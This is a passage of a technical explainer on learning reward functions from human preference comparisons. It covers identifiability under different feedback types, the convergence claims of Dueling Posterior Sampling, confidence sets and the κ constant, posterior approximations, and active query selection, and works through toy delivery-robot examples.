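If the person makes logistic mistakes, their choice probabilities provide the missing information. They choose B over A with log-odds of 2 and A over C with log-odds of 1. A's utility therefore exceeds C's by half as much as B's exceeds A's, so m must be −2.

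Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable under various kinds of feedback, even with unlimited data. They find that comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward more closely than noiseless ones, because the error rate shows how far apart two trajectories are in utility, while a noiseless answer gives only their order. The order may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

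However, Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the robot used a linear link to interpret the same answer rates for B against A and A against C, it would put the value of mud at −2.21 times that of the park instead of −2 times. It would still rank the trajectories correctly but would get the distances between them wrong.

Someone who never makes mistakes could provide the distances by comparing gambles. If they are indifferent between the road and a trip to the park that ends in mud with probability 2/3, then m is −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the values of whole trajectories up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

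### Moving utility along the path

When a person judges whole trajectories, their comparisons may also leave unclear which step deserves the credit. Consider a second robot, which carries parcels from a depot to a customer in two steps. It can climb to a bridge and cross it, or take a street to the market and cross that. The person assigns a utility of −1 to the climb, 5 to crossing the bridge, 0 to the street and 3 to crossing the market, so the bridge route is worth 4 and the market route 3. The only possible comparison is between these two routes, and it reveals just one of the utility's four dimensions. If the learner moves 3 units from the bridge crossing to the climb, each is worth 2 and the bridge route is still worth 4.

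This change is an example of potential-based shaping, which takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the utility of every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total utility changes by the last state's potential minus the first's. If all trajectories share a start state and an end state, this difference is the same for all of them, and no comparison can detect it. In the example, the bridge has potential 3 and the other places have potential 0.

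Whether the learner can make such a change depends on the dynamics and on what the utilities describe. If each utility is assigned to a state, an action and the next state, shaping works under any dynamics. If there is one utility per state-action pair, as with visit counts, the added amount must not depend on chance, so the state and action must determine the potential of the next state. They always do when the dynamics are deterministic.

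Skalse and colleagues study endless trajectories with a discount factor γ, where the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The end state drops out because its weight shrinks to zero, so the added term leaves comparisons unchanged if all start states have the same potential. Their rewards can depend on the next state. They assume the temperature of the noisy answers is known, so those answers also determine the reward's scale.

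| What the person judges | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every start state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Whole trajectories, logistic noise | Shaping with equal potential at every start state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Pieces of trajectory of any length from any state, logistic noise | Rewards of impossible transitions only |
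| Pieces of trajectory, no noise | Rewards of impossible transitions, and at least the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards of single transitions |
| Whole trajectories, no noise | At least shaping with equal potential at every start state, the scale, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Gambles over whole trajectories, no noise | Shaping with equal potential at every start state, the scale, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

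With logistic noise, comparisons of whole trajectories determine every trajectory's score up to a constant added to all of them. Comparisons of pieces of trajectories reveal more because the pieces can differ in length and start anywhere. The person could even compare a single transition with an empty piece, which is worth zero, and this would reveal that transition's reward. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower bound on the ambiguity and leave its exact extent open.

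### When the ambiguity matters

Planning needs less information than these comparisons provide. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies exactly when they agree on the optimal actions in every state, and they describe all the changes to a reward that preserve this agreement. They conclude that in a fixed environment, logistic comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy.

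For utilities that are linear in trajectory features, a short argument (not from their paper) gives the same conclusion and also covers changes in the dynamics. Suppose v·x = 0 for every pair of possible trajectories. Then v·φ(τ) equals the same q for all of them. A policy's expected features are an average over possible trajectories, so v·φ(π) is also q for every policy. Adding v to the utilities therefore changes every policy's expected utility by q and leaves their ranking the same. If the person compares only trajectories with the same start state, q may differ between start states, but the policy doesn't affect where the episode starts, so the ranking still doesn't change.

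This argument depends on which trajectories are possible, not on their probabilities. The first robot can therefore learn its utilities when the park is muddy with probability 0.2 and use them when the probability is 0.8. The learned utilities may be wrong, however, if new dynamics allow trajectories that used to be impossible.

Suppose that the park is never muddy while the robot is learning. The only comparison is then B against A, with x = (−2, 2, 0). The answers give no information about the utility of mud, so its estimate comes from the prior alone. With a prior centred on zero and equally uncertain about each utility, the estimate approaches (−0.5, 0.5, 0) as answers accumulate. This gives the correct difference of 1 between the utilities of park and road, but it wrongly ranks mud above road. The mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice while the park stays dry. If rain then raises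 the probability of mud to 0.8, the robot values the park policy at 0.1 and the road at −1.5, so it chooses the park policy, although the true values are −0.4 and 0. It would make the same choice even if mud were certain.

A learner that knows both the old and the new dynamics can detect this problem before it acts by checking whether the difference between the two policies' expected features lies in the span of the difference vectors it has tested. After the rain, park minus road is (−2, 1.2, 0.8), which is not a multiple of (−2, 2, 0), so the robot cannot tell from the earlier answers which policy is better. Before choosing, it should ask about a muddy trajectory, which it could show in simulation.

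Shaping can cause the same problem. Suppose that roadworks divert the parcel robot to the market whenever it climbs towards the bridge. This diverted route is truly worth 2, while the street followed by the market is worth 3. If the learned utilities shift 3 units from the bridge to the climb, the learner would value the diverted route at 5 and choose it. If diversions had occasionally happened before, the person could have compared these two routes, which would have shown that the climb is worth 1 less than the street.

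Skalse and colleagues also prove a more pessimistic theorem about transfer, for feedback that depends on the reward only through averages over the next state. Wherever the old and new transition probabilities differ, a reward can match the true one on average under the old dynamics and have any average under the new. For example, suppose a move from the park is worth 1 if it leads to more park and −2 if it leads to mud. On a dry day, when the probability of mud is 0.2, the move's average value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A reward of 0 for more park and 2 for mud also averages 0.4. After rain, when the probability of mud is 0.8, the first reward averages −1.4 and the second averages 1.6.

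This affects all feedback that could be calculated from the expected utility of each action, including demonstrations by an optimal expert. It doesn't affect comparisons of actual trajectories, because the person sees whether the robot ended up in mud. The two rewards in the example rank B and C differently, so one comparison can tell them apart. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, because rewards that depend only on the present state and action leave nothing to redistribute among the outcomes.

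### Does Dueling Posterior Sampling find the true utilities?

Because of the undetectable constant, one published claim cannot hold if taken literally. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, repeatedly draws utility vectors from the current posterior and follows the policies that would be best under them. Their Proposition 2 states that, with high probability, the sampled utilities converge to the true ones. But their episodes have a fixed length and their features are state-action visit counts, so no comparison can reveal the constant.

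The paper's formulas imply that the samples of w never converge along the vector of ones, though the paper doesn't make this calculation. The algorithm draws these samples from a Gaussian with covariance β²V⁻¹. The design matrix V is λI plus the sum of x xᵀ over past comparisons, and β never falls as data accumulate. Since the entries of every x sum to zero, multiplying V by the vector of ones gives λ times that vector. The variance in this direction is therefore β²/λ, however many comparisons there are. By the paper's formula for β, this is at least S², where S is the assumed upper limit on the length of the true utility vector. The mean in this direction stays at zero, whatever the true utilities are.

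For the first robot with λ = 1, asking each of the three questions 100 times gives V eigenvalues of about 1,330, 272 and 1. A large eigenvalue means that the comparisons provide a lot of information about that direction. The eigenvalue for the vector of ones is 1, which comes entirely from λ, so the comparisons provide no information there. The paper also proves that the algorithm visits every state-action pair infinitely often, but this doesn't change that, because the learner sees only differences between visit counts.

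Novoseller and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the appendix. Their proof of convergence needs β² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of V to approach zero, but that eigenvalue stays at λ. They therefore call a direction irrelevant if every policy has the same expected total along it, and give as an example the vector of ones, which is orthogonal to every observation. They then project the sampled utilities onto the relevant directions and continue the proof there. Proposition 2 should be restricted to these directions, but both the main text and the appendix state it for the whole utility vector.

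Appendix B of Novoseller's thesis extends the analysis to the logistic link, where each x xᵀ enters the matrix with a positive weight, so the vector of ones still has eigenvalue λ. Changing the link function cannot help identify a constant added to every utility, because the constant cancels before the link is applied.

The paper's next result, Theorem 1, is that the sampled policies converge to the optimal policy, and it does not depend on the missing constant. Adding k to all utilities adds kH to the value of every policy, under the true dynamics and any dynamics the algorithm might sample, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the relevant part of the utilities converges and one policy is strictly the best, the algorithm will eventually choose that policy almost every time.

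Other irrelevant directions do depend on the dynamics. For example, a robot might meet a red light half the time whichever route it takes. Comparisons can reveal whether the person dislikes waiting, but that dislike gives the robot no reason to prefer one route over another. An algorithm that is still learning the dynamics might wrongly estimate that one route has fewer red lights. Novoseller and colleagues show that the loss from such errors becomes negligible as the sampled dynamics approach the true ones. A learner that knows the dynamics from the start doesn't make these errors.

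In simulation tests of such an algorithm, the distance between the sampled and true utility vectors therefore need not shrink to zero. Subtracting the mean from each vector before comparing them removes the constant. This turns the robot's true utilities (0, 1, −2) into (1/3, 4/3, −5/3).

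## How is the utility vector estimated, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The learner needs a single utility vector for planning and an estimate of how wrong that vector might be. After only a few answers, the obvious choice, the vector with the highest likelihood, may not exist.

### When maximum likelihood runs away

Suppose the delivery robot has asked one question, and the person preferred B to A. The likelihood of w is then σ(w·x) with x = (−2, 2, 0). It is 0.982 for w = (−1, 1, 0) and 0.9997 for twice that vector, and it keeps rising towards 1 for larger multiples, so no finite w maximises it.

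The same thing happens whenever some w gives the preferred trajectory the higher utility in every comparison. Statisticians call such answers separable. If the person also prefers A to C, the true vector (0, 1, −2) gives the two answers a likelihood of 0.644. Doubling the vector raises this to 0.865, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 0.99995.

The estimate stops growing only if some answers conflict. If the person chooses B over A nine times and A over B once, the estimated utility gap is log 9 ≈ 2.2, but if they choose B all ten times, it is infinite. When the true gap is 2, the probability that all ten answers favour B is 28%. It rises to 62% when the gap is 3, so the problem is more common when the person has clear preferences.

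### Two ways to keep the weights finite

Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² from the log-likelihood, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector that maximizes this penalized log-likelihood is also the most probable one given the data if each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. With λ = 1, the estimate after the robot's first answer is (−0.37, 0.37, 0). Under this estimate, B's utility exceeds A's by 1.48, so the person would choose B again with probability 0.815.

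Schlaginhaufen and colleagues maximise the likelihood without a penalty, over all vectors up to a maximum length that they assume is known. This is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. As long as the answers are separable, the estimate has the maximum length, so the assumption determines its length and the answers do not. If the robot assumes a maximum of √5, which happens to be the length of the true vector, the first answer gives an estimate of (−1.58, 1.58, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.998.

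Pacchiano and colleagues' guarantee also needs a known limit W on the length of the true vector, and the penalised estimate ŵ may exceed it. They therefore project ŵ onto the allowed vectors, using the function

g(w) = Σ σ(w·xᵢ) xᵢ + λw

At ŵ the gradient of the penalised log-likelihood is zero, so g(ŵ) = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the difference vectors from the comparisons that the first trajectory won. For any other w, the first part of g(w) is the average value this sum would have if w were the true utility vector. The projection chooses the allowed vector whose g(w) is closest to the observed sum, with distance measured using V⁻¹, the inverse of the design matrix. This gives less weight to discrepancies in directions covered by many comparisons, where more random error has accumulated. If ŵ is already short enough, the projection does not change it.

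### An ellipsoid around the estimate

Around the projected estimate w̃, Pacchiano and colleagues draw the confidence set

‖w − w̃‖_V ≤ 2κβ, where ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv)

This is an ellipsoid: narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested often and wide in the others. In their version, V is κλ times the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over past comparisons. The number κ depends on the link function and is explained below. The other factor is

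β = √λ W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd)))

where d is the number of features, t the round, B a limit on the length of any trajectory's feature vector and δ the accepted probability of failure. By a result of Faury and colleagues (2020), the true w lies inside the ellipsoid in every round at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can therefore check the set after each answer without weakening the guarantee.

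The ellipsoid also limits the error in the estimate of any utility difference w·x to ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} times the radius, where x is the difference vector. If V is the identity plus the sum of x xᵀ, and the robot asks about B against A 100 times, the multiplier ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} falls to 0.10 for B against A but is still 1.22 for B against C, which depends on mud. The ellipsoid never shrinks in directions that no comparison can test.

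A learner that knows the dynamics can do the same for two policies by replacing x with the difference between their expected feature vectors. A later section shows how algorithms use this to choose policies.

### What κ measures

An answer depends on w·x only through the probability of a preference. Where the link function σ is flatter, a change in w·x changes that probability less, so w·x is harder to estimate from the answers. The constant κ measures how flat σ can be. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(w·x) over the utility vectors and comparisons that the analysis allows. For the logistic link, 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

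| Utility difference | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Average number of answers per mistake | 1/σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 | 22,028 |

The third column explains the fourth, because the learner has to count mistakes to distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 12, and at a difference of 10 the person makes about one mistake in 22,000 answers.

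Because utility adds up over steps, κ can grow exponentially with episode length. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, who discount later steps by a factor γ, give its order as e^(2BLH). Here B is now the upper limit on the length of the utility vector, L is the upper limit on the length of one step's feature vector, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. If B = L = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. But κ describes the worst case, and the two trajectories in most actual comparisons may be much closer in utility.

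### From κ to its square root

The full factor κ in the first ellipsoid comes from comparing values of g. For any two utility vectors, g(w₁) − g(w₂) = G(w₁ − w₂), where G is λ times the identity plus a sum of terms sᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. Each sᵢ is an average slope of the link between the two vectors, so it is at least 1/κ, and G is at least V/κ in every direction. Therefore

‖w₁ − w₂‖_V ≤ √κ ‖w₁ − w₂‖_G = √κ ‖g(w₁) − g(w₂)‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ κ ‖g(w₁) − g(w₂)‖_{V⁻¹}

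The worst slope appears twice, each time as √κ. The factor of 2 in the radius comes from the projection. The true w is one of the allowed vectors, so in the distance measured by g, the projected estimate is at least as close to ŵ as the true w is. By the triangle inequality, the projected estimate is then at most twice as far from the true w as ŵ is.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues start instead from the height of the log-likelihood. A 2024 result by Lee and colleagues limits how far the log-likelihood at the estimate can exceed its value at the true w. The limit, h, grows with log(1/δ) and with d log t but does not contain κ. Next comes the curvature. If v is the true vector minus the estimate, the log-likelihood falls by at least

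(1/2κ) Σ (v·xᵢ)²

on the way from the estimate to the true w. This also works when the estimate lies on the boundary, because no allowed direction leads uphill from there. Since the fall is at most h, Σ (v·xᵢ)² is at most 2κh, and taking the square root gives a distance of at most √(2κh). The slope has entered only once, before the square root. (The published proof has 1/κ instead of 1/2κ, leaving out a half from the Taylor integral. This makes the stated radius too small by a factor of up to √2 but doesn't affect the dependence on κ.)

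The saving is large because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the factor in the radius is √κ instead of κ, the learner needs κ times as many comparisons to offset it, rather than κ² times as many. For κ = 22, this is 22 times as many instead of 490, and for κ = 22,000, it is 22,000 times as many instead of about 485 million.

Weighting each x xᵀ by p(1 − p), the slope of the link at that comparison, removes κ from the confidence set. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that √κ then reappears in the regret bound. They keep V because the learner can update it and its inverse with little computation after each answer, whereas the weights all change whenever the estimate changes.

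Even the smaller radius can be useless in practice. Suppose the robot asks each of its three questions 100 times, with λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a maximum length of √5. The analysis must allow for values of w·x up to 6.3, which makes κ about 560, and the published formula gives a radius of 129. The ellipsoid then limits the error in the park policy's estimated advantage over the road policy to about 9.6 in either direction. The maximum length alone already confines the true advantage, which is 1.4, to between −6 and 6. The usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 0.23 after these 300 answers, which is small enough to settle the choice. The ellipsoid is meant for proofs about long-run behavior, and a learner that treated its width as the actual uncertainty would ask far too many questions.

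### Bayesian linear regression

Dueling Posterior Sampling avoids κ by using the linear link, which has the same slope everywhere. With the temperature absorbed into the utilities, this link gives Pr(y = 1) = 1/2 + w·x, so y − 1/2 has mean w·x. Novoseller and colleagues treat y − 1/2 as an ordinary numerical measurement of w·x. If its noise were Gaussian with variance s² and the prior on w were Gaussian with mean zero, the posterior would be Gaussian too, with

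mean ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ (yᵢ − 1/2) xᵢ and covariance s²V⁻¹

where V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and λ is s² divided by the prior variance. The mean is the same as the ridge regression estimate, which minimises squared errors plus λ‖w‖².

The robot's first two answers can be worked through by hand with λ = 1. For B against A, x = (−2, 2, 0) and y = 1. This x is an eigenvector of V with eigenvalue 1 + 8 = 9, so V⁻¹ just divides it by 9:

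ŵ = (1/2)(−2, 2, 0)/9 = (−0.11, 0.11, 0)

As in the earlier example of a park that was never muddy, mud keeps its prior value of zero and so ranks above road.

Next the person compares C with A and prefers A, so x = (−2, 1, 1) and y = 0. The sum Σ (yᵢ − 1/2)xᵢ becomes (−1, 1, 0) + (1, −0.5, −0.5) = (0, 0.5, −0.5), and ŵ solves

| V | | | × ŵ | = Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −6 | −2 | road | 0 |
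| −6 | 6 | 1 | park | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | mud | −0.5 |

The solution from the two answers is (0.07, 0.20, −0.28), which ranks the three grounds correctly. On a dry day, the park policy has expected counts (1, 1.8, 0.2) and an estimated value of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the road policy, so the robot correctly chooses the park. If the probability of mud rises to 0.8, the park policy's estimated value falls to 0.10 and the robot correctly switches to the road.

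If the person had picked C over A, which they would do 27% of the time, the estimate would have been (−0.15, 0.09, 0.06), with mud above road. The covariance would have been the same, because V depends on the questions and not on the answers, so a surprising answer doesn't change the model's uncertainty.

The estimated utilities are much smaller than the true ones, which are (0.33, 1.33, −1.67) after subtracting the constant that no comparison can reveal. Part of the gap comes from λ, which pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few answers. The rest comes from the linear link and would remain with unlimited data. With the temperature absorbed, the link is valid only for utility differences between −1/2 and 1/2, but the true differences are 2, −1 and 3. The regression can't reproduce them because no answer counts for more than 1/2, so it fits the preference rates instead. If the robot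 kept asking each question equally often, the estimate would converge to (0.06, 0.22, −0.28), about a sixth of the true size. These utilities would also imply that the person prefers B to C with probability 1.006.

Planning depends on the proportions between the utilities, not on their scale. The table compares the three estimators on the same two answers. The last column gives the probability of mud at which the robot would switch from the park to the road.

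| Estimator | After B over A | After A over C as well | Switches to the road at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (−0.11, 0.11, 0) | (0.07, 0.20, −0.28) | 0.54 |
| Logistic with penalty, λ = 1 | (−0.37, 0.37, 0) | (0.09, 0.33, −0.43) | 0.63 |
| Logistic, length at most √5 | (−1.58, 1.58, 0) | (0.48, 1.29, −1.77) | 0.53 |
| True utilities, centred | | (0.33, 1.33, −1.67) | 0.67 |

The estimate with limited length is closest to the true vector but has the worst switching point, so an estimate's distance from the true utilities does not reliably predict how well the robot will act. With only two answers, the ranking of the estimators is partly due to chance.

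As Novoseller acknowledges in her thesis, the Gaussian posterior is not exact, since an answer with two possible values does not have Gaussian noise. Dueling Posterior Sampling therefore widens the covariance to β²V⁻¹, where β here is

β = R √(2 log(√det V / (λ^(d/2) δ))) + √λ S

R measures the size of the noise and is at most 1, S is an upper bound on the length of w, and β grows roughly as the square root of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. With probability 1 − δ, the true w stays within β of the estimate in the V norm. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded with mean zero and that the linear link is correct, but the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. The guarantee doesn't apply to the robot example because the person's choices there follow the logistic link.

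The widening makes a big difference when there are few answers. After the two answers above, the estimated advantage of the park policy is 0.16. Suppose s = 1/2, which is the standard deviation of a coin toss scored as ±1/2. The advantage then has a standard deviation of 0.38, and a utility vector drawn from the posterior favours the park 67% of the time. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is at least 3.0, which raises the standard deviation to at least 2.3 and lowers the chance that a draw favours the park to 53% or less.

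Assuming the wrong link seems to affect performance little in simulation. Novoseller and colleagues generated preferences with both logistic and linear links and ran their algorithm with linear regression and with two Gaussian-process models of utility. The algorithm performed well with all three models, though the Gaussian processes often did best. The experiments measured the reward collected, which depends on choosing good policies, so they don't show that the estimated utilities or their uncertainties were accurate.

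### Posteriors for the logistic link

A learner that uses the logistic link and a Gaussian prior gets a posterior with no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak, which is the penalised maximum likelihood estimate from above. The covariance comes from the curvature there:

covariance = (λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹, with pᵢ = σ(ŵ·xᵢ)

This covariance depends on the answers through ŵ, unlike the linear model's. A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum if the learner can already predict its outcome with near certainty.

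The approximation is poor when the posterior is skewed. After the robot's single answer in favour of B over A, the exact posterior for the utility gap between them peaks at 1.48 but has a longer tail on the right, because the answer is strong evidence against large negative gaps and almost no evidence against large positive ones.

| Utility of B minus utility of A | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
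|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Standard deviation | 2.08 | 1.90 |
| Probability that A is better | 17% | 22% |

A policy's expected utility is linear in w, so its average over the posterior is the dot product of φ(π) and the posterior mean of w. A learner that must act once on what it currently knows should therefore plan with the posterior mean. The Laplace approximation gives the posterior's peak instead.

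Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the posterior with a large sample. It takes a random walk through possible utility vectors, choosing steps so that, in the long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. The method requires calculating only the prior times the likelihood and can approximate a posterior of any shape, but it takes a lot of computing time.

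Novoseller compares the Laplace approximation with Monte Carlo sampling for the linear link, using three utilities and a Gaussian prior cut off at length 1. With 10,000 preferences generated from a true utility vector of (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), whose length is 0.88, the two methods gave similar results. With (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), whose length is 0.95, they visibly differed. The Laplace approximation put some probability on vectors longer than 1, which the prior rules out, while the Monte Carlo sample stayed within the limit. More data therefore does not remove this error if the true vector is close enough to the boundary. The methods also visibly differed after 10 and after 100 preferences collected by her algorithm, when the posterior was still far from Gaussian.

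Novoseller's plots do not show how much the difference would affect the choice of policy. A logistic model with an ordinary Gaussian prior has no boundary, so only the small-sample problem applies to it. Novoseller used Monte Carlo for calculations that required an accurate posterior, and noted that the Laplace approximation takes less computation.

### When utility is not linear in the features

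All the estimators so far assume that someone has chosen features in which utility is linear. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, drop this assumption. Their robot plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets that are worth different amounts to the person. A linear model would need several features, such as the distance to each target, but a flexible function needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

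A Gaussian-process prior on the utility function f makes the utilities of any set of trajectories jointly Gaussian. The correlation between two trajectories' utilities falls as their features become less similar, so each answer also gives information about similar trajectories. The linear model with a Gaussian prior is the special case in which the covariance between the utilities of two trajectories is proportional to φ(τ1)·φ(τ2). Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so f is set to zero at an arbitrary reference point.

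They use a Gaussian link function. The posterior again has no simple formula, so they use the Laplace approximation for the utilities of the compared trajectories instead of for w. N comparisons involve 2N utilities, so the covariance matrix has 2N rows and columns, whereas a linear model's matrix stays the same size as comparisons are added. The method also needs the number of features to be small.

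Planning also becomes harder, because φ(π) no longer determines a policy's value when f is nonlinear. Bıyık and colleagues don't face this problem because their dynamics are deterministic, so each plan from a given start leads to only one trajectory. If outcomes were random, the learner would have to average f over the possible trajectories. Novoseller and colleagues model the utilities of single state-action pairs, even in their Gaussian-process versions, so a trajectory's utility remains a sum over steps, as value iteration requires.

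## Which trajectories should the person be asked to compare?

The delivery robot has only three possible comparisons, but a robot arm or a car has a nearly unlimited number. Many of these would teach the learner little, because the answer is predictable or the two trajectories have nearly the same features. People tire of answering, so the learner should pick its questions carefully. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning.

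### Constructing the question

A learner that knows the dynamics can construct trajectories to compare, whereas a learner without a dynamics model can show only those it has already run. For the delivery robot, B and C are two outcomes of the same policy. If the robot runs the park policy twice on a dry day, it gets one of each with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, but if it knows the dynamics, it can show this pair at any time. The dynamics also limit the choice of trajectories. Comparing three steps in mud with three in the park would be a sensitive test of how much the person dislikes mud, but the robot can produce neither trajectory because its first step is always on road.

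*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) constructs questions about a simulated car driving among other vehicles. Each question consists of a starting state, the movements of the other vehicles and two sequences of actions for the car. The dynamics are deterministic, so each sequence of actions gives exactly one trajectory. The method searches over these continuous quantities for the best pair of trajectories, and considers only trajectories that the car could drive.

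### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair by a criterion called volume removal. The learner keeps a probability distribution over w. For a question with difference vector x, let m be the average of σ(w·x) over this distribution, which is the learner's own prediction of how likely the person is to prefer τ1. An answer multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the likelihood of that answer. Before rescaling, the total probability left is m if the person prefers τ1 and 1 − m if they prefer τ2, so the two answers remove 1 − m and m. The learner looks for the question that removes the most in the worse case:

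maximise min(1 − m, m)

The highest value is 1/2, when the learner predicts both answers with equal probability. If the person never makes mistakes, this rule is sensible because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the true utilities faster than methods that chose questions at random or did not construct their own.

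When people do make mistakes, an answer can be unpredictable either because the learner doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't tell which trajectory is better. Volume removal treats these cases alike. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the same trajectory twice is a global optimum of the criterion. Such a question has x = 0, so m is 1/2, but the answer carries no information. The paper concludes that volume removal works in practice because the search usually stops at a local optimum, which may be a better question than the global optimum.

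The criterion also doesn't help choose the first question if the prior is symmetric around zero. Each w is then as likely as −w, which reverses the prediction, so m is 1/2 for every pair.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about w the most. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer that has probability p. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information gain is

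I(x) = h(m) − E[h(σ(w·x))]

where E is the average over the learner's distribution. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w, which comes from the person's own difficulty in choosing. A question scores well only if the learner can't predict the answer but the person, whatever their utilities, could give it with confidence.

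Suppose the delivery robot has narrowed w down to two equally likely candidates. One is the true vector, (0, 1, −2), and the other is (0, 1, 1), which would describe someone who likes mud as much as the park.

| Comparison | Probability of preferring the first if w = (0, 1, −2) | If w = (0, 1, 1) | Prediction m | Volume removed, worse case | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
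| B against A | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| C against A | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| B against C | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.274 | 0.21 |

Volume removal selects the useless question in the first row. Information gain selects C against A, which the two kinds of person would tend to answer in opposite ways. B against C is less informative because someone who likes mud as much as the park would have to choose at random.

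The learner estimates both averages from a sample of utility vectors drawn from its distribution, and the calculation takes about as long as for volume removal. Choosing the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the learner picks questions one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that this greedy choice loses little, because an answer never adds more information, on average, after other answers than it would have added before them.

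They tested the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task they generated 500,000 random questions to choose from and simulated 100 people with random utility vectors. They measured the cosine of the angle between the learned and true vectors, which ignores scale. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. Its questions also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions did.

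They then asked 15 people about the driving and tossing simulations and 12 about a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each criterion, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart. At the end, they saw one trajectory optimised for the utilities learned with each criterion and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05 for both tasks).

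This is good evidence that information gain is the better of the two criteria. However, no participant answered randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't show how much active selection helps real people. The researchers also had participants rank the features first, to make their answers more consistent. A person who hasn't thought about the features beforehand may be harder to learn from.

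Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated people answer "about equal". Their model has a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can notice:

Pr(prefer τ1) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − w·x))

The probability of preferring τ2 has the same form with the sign of w·x reversed, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person who values both trajectories equally answers "about equal" 46% of the time. Offering this answer reduced wrong answers under both criteria, and it stops identical trajectories from being the global optimum of volume removal.

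### Costs of an informative question

Each question takes some of the person's time. If c(x) is the penalty for this in bits, the learner can choose the question that maximises I(x) − c(x) and stop when this difference is negative for every question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, because of the diminishing returns, a longer series of questions would not be worth asking at that point either. With a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, the delivery robot in the table would ask the person to compare C with A once and then stop, whatever the answer.

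But information about w does not always help with planning. On a dry day, the park policy is worth 1.4 under the first candidate vector and 2 under the second, and the road is worth 0 under both. The robot should turn into the park either way, so it doesn't need to ask. After heavy rain, the park policy's value falls to −0.4 under the first vector and stays at 2 under the second, so the person's answer determines the route. A learner that knows the dynamics can check whether an answer would change the route before asking, but the information-gain formula does not include this check.

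Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that the formula can also keep selecting mediocre trajectories, so the person may think that the robot is not learning. The first term favours pairs of trajectories with equal utility under the current estimate, and the second favours pairs with very different features. If the available feature vectors fill a ball around zero, the pairs that best meet both conditions lie on its equator, at right angles to the estimated w, where estimated utility is zero. As the estimate improves, the true utilities of these trajectories also get close to zero.

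In an alternative method, CMA-ES-IG, the person ranks several trajectories at a time instead of comparing two. The method draws candidates from a region of feature space that shifts towards what the person has ranked highly, then groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each, so that the options are good but still look different. In tests with people teaching a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, non-expert users reportedly preferred CMA-ES-IG to the other methods for finding behaviour they liked.

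### Asking in batches

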